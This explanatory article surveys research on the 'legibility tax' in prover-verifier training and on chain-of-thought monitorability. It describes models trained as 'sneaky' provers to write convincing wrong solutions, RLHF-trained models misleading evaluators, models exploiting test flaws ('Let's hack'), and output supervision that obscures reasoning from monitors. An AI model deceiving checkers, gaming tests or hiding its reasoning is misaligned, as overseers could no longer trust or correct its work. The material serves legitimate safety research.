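# The legibility tax and whether frontier AI developers will pay it

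## What are checkability training and the legibility tax?

Checkability training trains a language model so that a weaker judge, such as a smaller model, can reliably tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. In published experiments, models trained this way have answered fewer questions correctly than models trained for correctness alone, and this loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Both terms come from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), an OpenAI study that used grade-school math problems.

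In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became very good at them, but its written solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was correct. The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors had reliably judged solutions from before this training, but they were slower on the later ones and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer is most useful.

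A reviewer given one of the correct but garbled solutions must either accept it without being able to check it or reject correct work.

### Why rewarding correct answers does not produce clear writing

The training that produced those solutions is reinforcement learning on correct answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that prominent published recipes for reasoning models mainly reward the outcome and do not grade the steps. The Chinese developer DeepSeek set out one such recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 separate attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one (or, for code, runs the attempt against test cases) and assigns a reward $r_i$. It then scores each attempt relative to the other 15:

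$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The training step makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A clearly written attempt and a barely intelligible one both score about +1.7 if they end in the correct number.

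DeepSeek rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between set tags but placed no other constraints on the reasoning, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

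The formula doesn't penalise clear writing, though, and a model starts this stage with habits it learned from human text. It is unclear how long those habits last. Kirchner and colleagues slightly penalised their prover for drifting from the starting model, but its solutions still became unintelligible. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) attribute the risk to the source of the training signal. Earlier methods relied almost entirely on text that people had written or rated. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not, so using much more of it might move models away from readable language.

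Measurements from 2025 were more reassuring than that argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) used an AI rater to grade how easily a person could follow the reasoning of five models on hard problems. All five scored above 97%. One was DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike its predecessor R1-Zero, had been trained for readability. The rater saw only problems that the models had solved, and monitorability has fallen in some newer models. Even so, these scores suggest that outcome-based training risks making reasoning unreadable but won't necessarily do so.

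### Three meanings of "legible AI"

"Legible AI" can mean a final answer that someone can check, a final answer that is pleasant to read, or a chain of thought that shows what the model is doing. A text can have one of these properties without the others.

Legibility, as the prover–verifier work uses the word, is how easily a person or another trusted judge can follow a piece of work and spot its errors. Kirchner and colleagues compare it to the written opinions that courts produce to support their decisions. Checkability is narrower, and researchers can test it. It is a property of a pair: a prover, the model that writes a solution, and a verifier, usually a weaker model, that scores whether the solution is correct. Let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts solution $z$ to problem $x$, and 0 if it rejects it. The ideal has two conditions:

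- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** for every problem, and for every prover of the same model family (including one built to deceive), the verifier rejects any incorrect solution.

A verifier must meet both conditions to be useful. It could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, but then it would give no protection against a bad prover. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. Real models meet neither condition exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a high rate of correct, accepted solutions and a low rate of false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.

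Checkability training works towards both conditions over repeated rounds. In each round, researchers first train the verifier to score solutions whose correctness they already know. They then train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. The researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stop working and the prover has to find subtler ones.

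One of OpenAI's published sneaky solutions shows how different checkability is from readability, or how smoothly a text reads. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times her age, and Shawna's father is five times Shawna's age. The solution is written in tidy full sentences and correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36 instead of 45. Readers will catch the mistake if they do the multiplication, but not if they go by tone.

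Training on human approval can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. After this training, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were not necessarily more accurate. Evaluators also accepted a substantially larger share of the wrong answers as correct. Wrong answers misled people far less often when the researchers trained with a more accurate reward, so the damage came from rewarding an imperfect measure of correctness.

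In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) makes a subtler complaint that also applies to correct proofs. Human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. AI polish can remove these traces and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

Formal mathematics can have the reverse combination, being checkable but unpleasant to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with 20.6 MB of proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every inference. Whether a proof is checkable depends on who or what is checking it. For that program, the proofs were about as checkable as anything can be. People needed to audit only 55.6 KB of statements, but these contained 218 purpose-built definitions, and few specialists could judge them.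 *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, a preprint by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), reports that one of the ten results was still in dispute four weeks later. It contrasts them with an OpenAI result from May 2026, for which five mathematicians published a short, digested version the same day and which entered the literature within weeks.

### Reasoning that shows what a model is doing

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Users often see only a summary of it. Korbak and colleagues explain that this text can be revealing because nearly all frontier models use the transformer, an architecture that can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps of computation before it writes the next piece of text. A long enough train of reasoning therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Models also tend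 to think out loud when they don't need to, which is useful to an observer but less dependable.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing, including whether it is misbehaving. The observer is often another model that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. Models have sometimes made this easy by writing phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

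None of this requires the reasoning to be correct. Emmons and colleagues give full marks to a chain that tries wrong approaches, provided that a person can follow it and it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. (They call the first quality "legibility", which differs from Kirchner's use of the word.) A rambling chain full of mistakes would be very useful to a monitor if it contained a plan to cheat, even though it would be useless as a proof.

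A model can also give a correct answer after a chain of thought that does not support it. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid chains passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. These models had 124 million parameters and learned from worked examples, without reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from this percentage how often frontier models do the same.

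A judge that can read a model's reasoning may still fail to spot plausible errors in it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, including the reasoning, and a reference answer. In one analysis, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the copy fits. Across analyses by three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it used "partially correct" more than twice as often as the human reviewers did.

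Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility, which lets a judge verify a solution however the model reached it, from explainability, which describes how the model reached the solution, whether or not its method was good. Their experiment did not separate the two, because a single text served as both chain of thought and solution. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the loss of accuracy and suggest that a second model, a translator, could rewrite finished solutions in checkable form. Current reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer, so a developer can reward clarity in the answer without grading the chain. This matters because, as Korbak and colleagues warn, rewarding the chain directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Rewarding the final answer also puts some pressure on the chain, but less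 directly.

### Which kind of tax

An alignment tax is any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, roughly meaning that it behaves as people intend, compared with leaving it unaligned. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team and later co-wrote the prover–verifier paper, separated three kinds in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- **Performance taxes:** the aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned baseline.
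- **Development taxes:** the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback.
- **Time-to-deployment taxes:** the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

The legibility tax is a performance tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* defines it as the gap in accuracy between a model trained to be checkable and one trained only to be correct. Checkability training plausibly incurs the other two taxes too, since someone has to train a verifier and the alternating rounds take time, but the term does not cover them.

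Leike also proposed converting a performance tax into a monetary cost. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to match the baseline's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. This figure is more practical for a developer than a few lost benchmark points, but it applies only where extra attempts recover the lost accuracy.

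Training can impose a tax on one measure while improving another. Leike's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, whose scores on some standard benchmarks initially fell. On average, people still preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The tolerable tax also depends on how the model is used. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a model sold in a competitive market, while a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for models doing alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers.

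According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with an alignment tax, which are to reduce it or to find ways to get it paid. For the legibility tax, much depends on frontier developers, the few companies training models at or near the limit of current capability. Do they train the models they release with checkability or readability objectives? Where such training reduces accuracy, what would make them accept the loss?

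## How much accuracy did prover–verifier training cost?

In the best-known experiment, Kirchner and colleagues measured a loss of about 20 percentage points. A model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of a set of grade-school word problems, while one trained only for correctness solved about 80%. In the one known reproduction, a much weaker model lost about 35 points. Neither team used a model that reasons at length before it answers, as current frontier models do. The results show that a legibility tax can arise, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a frontier developer would lose today.

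### The game behind the training

Prover–verifier training grew out of *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a mostly theoretical paper with two toy experiments. It studied a limited but trustworthy verifier that has to answer yes-or-no questions. A more capable prover sends the verifier messages that always argue for "yes". These messages can help when the true answer is yes, but are attempts to mislead when it is no. The verifier doesn't know which case it is in, so a message is useful only as far as the verifier can check it.

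Whether reliable checking emerges depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its strategy, and the prover's best option is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". Training also fails if the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, because it can then adopt a fixed answer that happens to be right for that question and never learn to check anything.

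The prover–verifier game works when the verifier commits to a way of checking before it sees the question, on the assumption that the prover will then look for the best way to exploit it. Game theorists call a stable outcome under this order of play a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that reaching one is both necessary and sufficient for a checking procedure that is complete and sound. If both players commit at the same time, good procedures are still stable, but so are some useless ones, such as ignoring the prover.

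One of the researchers' toy tasks used 10-by-10 images of red and blue squares, each containing a single plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour of the plus but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. Every "yes" from the verifier was still right, and 99% were right when the researchers optimised the messages directly. Under the same attacks, a verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover got none of its "yes" answers right.

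A legibility tax could not have appeared in these experiments, because the prover only had to argue for "yes" and never had to find the right answer itself. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover both to solve the problem and to persuade the verifier, and these goals can conflict.

### From the game to a training loop

Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in their version of the game too, a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to meeting both conditions for checkability, completeness and soundness. Completeness requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem, so in theory there is no legibility tax. But the proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions. A language model is much more limited, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium. The tax is therefore a result for particular models under a particular training method, not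 a consequence of the definition of checkability.

The data came from GSM, a public set of grade-school maths problems, plus 100,000 synthetic problems that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. They gave half of the training problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same one. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had undergone light training on mathematical text. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round then went as follows:

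1. The researchers collected solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. In the opening round, only the starting prover supplied them.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect solutions to the same problem.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning. A prompt assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer and told the model not to point the flaw out.
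4. They ended the round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and added the new solutions to the pool for the next verifier.

In this loop, the program that grades solutions checks only whether the final answer matches the known one, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. The verifier therefore learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right.

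In step 2, the verifier gives each solution a score $V(x,z)$ that can be any number. Training raises the probability, under a standard model of comparisons, that the correct solution $z^+$ beats the incorrect solution $z^-$:

$$P(z^+ \text{ beats } z^-) = \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap widens. Another term keeps the scores centred near zero.

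Only the mixture of solutions that the verifier trained on carried over from one round to the next. The helpful prover started afresh each round but still became more accurate in later rounds, so the improvement must have come from better verifiers or longer rounds. Rounds grew longer because the sneaky prover needed more steps to catch up each time, and the helpful prover trained alongside it.

### How the reward can penalise a correct solution

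Kirchner and colleagues tried several rewards for the prover, and the one that worked best for legibility was "signed relative convincingness". For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in its assigned role. Subtracting the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score gives a centred score $V'$, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

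where $a$ is $+1$ if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and $-1$ if it does not. Take four solutions with centred scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and suppose that those scoring 2 and −1 are correct.

| Centred verifier score | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | incorrect | −1 | 1 |
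| −1 | correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | incorrect | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution with a below-average score earns −1, the same as both wrong solutions. Training for correctness alone would have rewarded the two correct solutions equally. If all four solutions had been correct, two of them would still have earned −1. A wrong solution scoring 0.5 would have earned −0.5, more than the correct solution that earned −1.

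The legibility tax could arise partly because the prover learns to avoid some methods that produce right answers but that the verifier scores poorly, though Kirchner and colleagues did not test this. The harm should be greatest where the verifier ranks wrong solutions above right ones, which a small verifier probably does most often on hard problems. Better verifiers would then reduce the harm, which fits the rise in accuracy over the rounds, though that rise has other possible explanations. But scores are centred separately for each problem, so the prover doesn't lose reward on a hard problem merely because the verifier scores all its solutions low.

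The researchers put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went worse with a reward that was closer to the theory. That reward gave a solution the verifier's score if it fitted the prover's role and −2 if it did not. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to learn to make them convincing, and the number of steps it needed to fool each new verifier did not rise consistently. The researchers suspected that the two roles had developed different styles, so that a verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics.

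A very small model trained to guess which role had written a solution gave some support to this. Under signed relative convincingness, its score was close to 1 (perfect separation) by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 (guessing) throughout the last. Under the alternative reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart. The researchers ran no human study with that reward because training had gone poorly, so the experiment can't show whether a reward that puts correctness first would have reduced the tax at a similar level of legibility.

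### What the training cost and what it bought

For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, under the 45-second limit described earlier. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of training, worked for at most four hours, and got no feedback on whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They also excluded about a third of the problems in each round, those on which 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. The model solved the remaining problems only some of the time, which is when a human check is most useful.

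Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end they judged them about as well as they had judged the starting model's solutions, even though the model had become much better at the problems. Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to judge, and prover–verifier training prevented this.

Kirchner and colleagues present the accuracies in charts. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put them at 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the correctness-only model. OpenAI says in its summary that the method achieved half of the improvement from optimising for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model's accuracy was about 40%.

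The 20-point loss doubled the share of wrong answers, from one in five to two in five. A developer would give up half of the accuracy gained through reinforcement learning. The published results aren't enough to convert this loss into extra computing, the measure Leike proposed. In the closest test, the verifier picked the highest-scoring of several solutions by the helpful prover, and it picked correct ones more often in later rounds. But the researchers had ensured that half of the solutions in each set were correct, so the test shows how good the verifier was, not how much accuracy the prover could recover with more attempts.

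The sneaky prover also got better at writing convincing wrong solutions. Its early ones often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound with a flaw in one place, according to GPT-4, which graded them portion by portion. Contractors still caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. The contractor result is weaker than the others because it comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. If it holds, the model became better at deceiving people when prompted to as it became more legible to them in normal use.

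### A larger or smaller verifier

The verifier's size affected both the prover's accuracy and its legibility. Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers with compute ranging from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. Training behaved much the same when the verifier had between about a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover was both weak and hard to follow. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, who is 45, one prover trained this way rambled about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. The verifier may have been too weak to check the solutions at all.

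When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to judge and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They also acknowledge that the failures at both extremes of verifier size might be due to poor settings, since they had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one size.

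A developer can't necessarily avoid the tax by using the largest verifier available, because that may eliminate the legibility as well as the loss of accuracy. Within the workable range, though, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of three separately trained attackers found an exploit within 8,000 training steps in any round after the first. When it had a thousandth, two of the three could still exploit it until the fourth round.

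In another variant, the prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was right. This prover reached a higher peak accuracy with larger verifiers. But contractors in the pilot judged its solutions no better in later rounds than in earlier ones, so a high score from a tougher verifier was not enough to make the solutions easier for people to check.

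### How much weight the 20-point figure can bear

The human study followed one prover–verifier pair on one dataset, and several features of the set-up probably made the accuracy loss look larger than it needed to be. Most importantly, the prover's working and its solution were a single text, as described earlier. Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic" for this reason. Accuracy was also still improving from round to round, so more rounds might have narrowed the gap.

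The loss may also have a cause unrelated to checkability itself. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round. The researchers think the shared weights may be responsible, because training a network to give wrong answers can damage its ability to give right ones. The solutions in the human study came from the last checkpoint of each round. If the reported accuracy did too, it reflects that drop. Training separate models for the two roles would show how much sharing weights matters, but the researchers did this only to attack finished verifiers.

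Other features of the experiment may have made the loss look smaller. GSM problems are easy and their solutions are fairly standard, so a clear solution is rarely far from the one a strong model would find anyway. A research-level proof or a large piece of software might have no short, clear route to the same result, and requiring one could reduce accuracy more. The starting prover had also seen human-written derivations, including some for the GSM training problems, which gave it a readable style to keep, although a repeat with a model that had no such training went broadly the same way. Finally, every training problem had a known answer. The researchers expect the method to be less useful where answers are too hard or expensive to collect, which includes much of the work that people would most like to be able to check.

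The choice of baseline raises a different problem. The correctness-only model became less legible as training went on, so at some earlier point it was more legible and less accurate than at the end. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier, but they knew of no principled way to choose when. They also used the same small penalty for drifting from the starting model in every experiment, and a larger penalty might have kept the solutions readable. If a model trained only for correctness but stopped at 60% accuracy were as easy to judge as the prover–verifier model, the tax would still be 20 points, but training with verifiers and sneaky provers would have gained nothing over stopping early. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal accuracy or at equal legibility.

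### Later work and the missing replication

Kim and Lee repeated the original training as a baseline for their proposed remedy. Their prover was Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available chat model from 2023, and their verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. They tested both training methods on 1,024 problems.

| | Starting model | Trained for correctness | Trained to be checkable | Share of the improvement kept |
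|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% (implied) | about 80% | about 60% | about half |
| Kim and Lee | 9.6% | 57.0% | 22.3% | about a quarter |

A gap of 35 points on that many problems is far too large to be chance, so the tax has appeared in two laboratories with different models. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some number of steps within a round. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because Kim and Lee changed the training. To speed it up, they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores. They also used a different reinforcement learning method and different prompts, and they stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. They ran no human study, so nobody knows whether legibility improved at all as accuracy fell. They suggest that the tax may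 have arisen partly because the prover had no room to think before writing its proof.

Current reasoning models do have that room, and a developer could apply a checkability reward to their final answers alone. In principle this should lower the tax, but there is no known replication on such a model. Theoretical work has continued. For instance, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) studies how a weak verifier can learn to interact with a strong, untrusted prover on tasks the verifier could not solve alone.

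The closest evidence on reasoning models concerns their chains of thought rather than their final answers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut correct chains off at successive points, gave each partial chain to a much weaker model, and recorded how often that model solved the problem. A chain that spells out its steps should help the weaker model more than one that skips them.

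More accurate models tended to write less helpful chains, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked eleventh of twelve for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate models and ranked first for helpfulness, with DeepSeek-R1 close behind it on both measures. Using only the models' overall ranks, the correlation is about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero with just twelve models.

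Helpful chains made errors easier to catch on some tasks. When a small model judged whether a chain of mathematical reasoning was correct, it raised fewer false alarms on chains from models that had scored well for helpfulness. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for chain length, perhaps because the small model lacked the facts it needed to check the chains.

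Roytburg and colleagues did not train any model to be checkable, and the models they compared differ in size, developer and training data as well as accuracy. Their correlation therefore doesn't show how much accuracy any one of these models would lose if its developer rewarded it for clear work. The researchers leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists because developers have not yet optimised for legibility.

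## Can a second model that rewrites solutions remove the cost?

In the one known experiment, adding a second model to rewrite finished solutions lowered accuracy on the test problems only from 57.0% to 56.9%. But the second model received the first one's answer and only had to repeat it, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. The experiment provides much less evidence that the rewritten solutions were easier to check.

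### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues proposed training one model to use its chain of thought purely for accuracy, and a second to turn that "scratch space" into a well-written proof. They suggested this because their own prover had to work out a solution and make it persuasive in the same text. They were also concerned about safety, because optimising a chain of thought directly might encourage a model to hide its intentions as well as make it less accurate.

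Kim and Lee turned the proposal into a new prover–verifier game. They first relaxed completeness, which in the original game requires the prover to be right on every problem. They thought this unnatural, because a model can fail some problems and still give good, checkable proofs for others. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions.

The game has four roles:

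- **Solver:** a model that the researchers train only for correct answers and then leave fixed.
- **Faithful translator:** it receives the problem and the solver's solution, and writes a proof that ends in the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right.
- **Sneaky translator:** it also receives the true answer, and writes a convincing proof of a different one.
- **Verifier:** a smaller model that scores the proofs, as before.

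The two translators are one model with two prompts. "Faithful" here means only that the final answers match. Elsewhere in AI research, the word usually describes reasoning that reflects how a model reached its answer, which is a much stronger property.

Kim and Lee proved that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, a stable outcome is equivalent to having a faithful translator and meeting both conditions for checkability. The solver's wrong answers would still come with proofs, but the verifier would reject every one. A user would then have the solver's full accuracy and a reliable warning about each mistake. As with the original theorem, there is no guarantee that training real language models will reach this outcome.

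### The reward when the solver is wrong

The researchers trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, using half for the solver and translators and half for the verifier, with 16 solver solutions per problem. They ran eight rounds much like the original ones, but gave recent proofs the most weight when training the verifier.

For each solver solution, the translator writes four versions in its assigned role. The researchers rescale the verifier's scores for those four so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If $v'$ is the rescaled score, the faithful translator's reward is

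$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if its answer differs from the solver's} \\ -2 & \text{if the answers match and } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if they match, } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is right} \\ -v' & \text{if they match, } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The last line changes the sign, so the translator loses reward for a convincing justification of a wrong answer. Suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer and have the scores below.

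| Rescaled verifier score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The penalty is weaker than it looks. When the solver is wrong, the ideal translator would write something the verifier rejects, yet the two least convincing versions earn the lowest rewards. With only four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing proof of a wrong answer is never penalized as heavily as an unconvincing one. The highest reward goes to a proof that scores just above average. Because this kind of training compares each version with the others in its group, and the group's average reward is about −1.45, even the most convincing wrong proof in the table would become slightly more likely. A milder penalty for low scores when the solver is wrong might fix this. Kim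 and Lee list other rewards and settings as future work.

Another difficulty is that the faithful translator is never given the true answer, so it can respond to the change of sign only if it can detect a mistake in the solver's working. The theorem doesn't require this, because it assumes a reward that always favours a more convincing proof, even of a wrong answer, and relies on the verifier to reject the wrong ones.

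### Accuracy without a test of legibility

Kim and Lee used the same models and number of test problems as in their reproduction of the original game, whose result is in the last row.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers in the whole test, but the prompt stated that answer and told the translator to end with it. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also have scored 57.0%.

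These figures count a correct answer whether or not the verifier accepts the proof. Someone who relies on the verifier would need to know how often the system gives a correct answer with an accepted proof, and how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof. Kim and Lee report neither, but they found that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. The faithful translator's proofs also generally became shorter and more structured. With a verifier a third of the size, the researchers saw only limited improvement in legibility. They ran no human study with either verifier.

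Shorter proofs aren't always easier to check, as one of their own examples shows. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver works out that the library lent 126 books on the second day, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out the 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator does the same but gives the answer as 126. The rewriting removed the addition, the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

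One example can't show how often this happens. But the solver's original solution was already clear, so the experiment probably didn't test whether a second model can make unintelligible solutions readable, which was the purpose of the proposal.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. The solver could reason step by step for up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the translator could then write up to 2,048 more. The ordinary prover had no separate allowance for reasoning, which Kim and Lee concede may explain part of the tax. They suggest letting it reason before it writes. If that closed the gap, a developer wouldn't need a second model. The 35-point gap is weak evidence that translators would reduce the tax for a frontier developer, because it comes from a 2023 chat model, one dataset of easy problems and this uneven comparison.

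### Current models already separate working from answer

Reasoning models get much of the benefit of a translator by separating their reasoning from their answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a training prompt that tells the model to put each in its own marked block. The model can use the reasoning block freely, but the prompt forbids any explanation in the answer block, so a verifier can check only the bare answer. To train for checkability, a developer would have to ask for a justification in the answer block and reward the model for writing a good one.

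That reward should reduce accuracy less than it did in the original experiment. The model does the hard thinking before it starts its justification, in text that the verifier doesn't score. It can try three methods there and present only the one that worked. The 20-point tax may therefore not apply to such models, though this is untested.

Some accuracy could still be lost because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the justification. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training only the output can change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, each output depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to produce safe-looking outputs, rewarding the outputs reinforces that reasoning. These findings are about whether a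 monitor can still spot bad behaviour, not about accuracy. But if rewarding a neat justification made the reasoning neater in the same way, the model might explore less and solve fewer problems.

A related post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, describes using separate models for the reasoning and the output, an idea it credits to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo under the name "mind & face". The solver–translator design also keeps the solver fixed, so training the translator cannot change how the solver reasons. This may be the best argument for a second model, even if the legibility tax on reasoning models is small or zero.

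### Rewriting with models that nobody trained for it

Several recent systems prompt an existing model to rewrite finished work for a checker. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model broke mathematical proofs into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. The same model then checked each module separately, treating the modules it depended on as correct.

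Putting an earlier result next to the step that uses it helps the checker catch errors that are easy to miss in a long text. In a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The checker caught the error when the two were side by side.

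On 16 AI-written research proofs containing 24 errors identified by mathematicians, one run of the method found 66% of the errors, while judging the original text directly found 54%. About three-quarters of the objections were correct with either approach. The method also did better than direct judging on published papers with known errors, but both missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.

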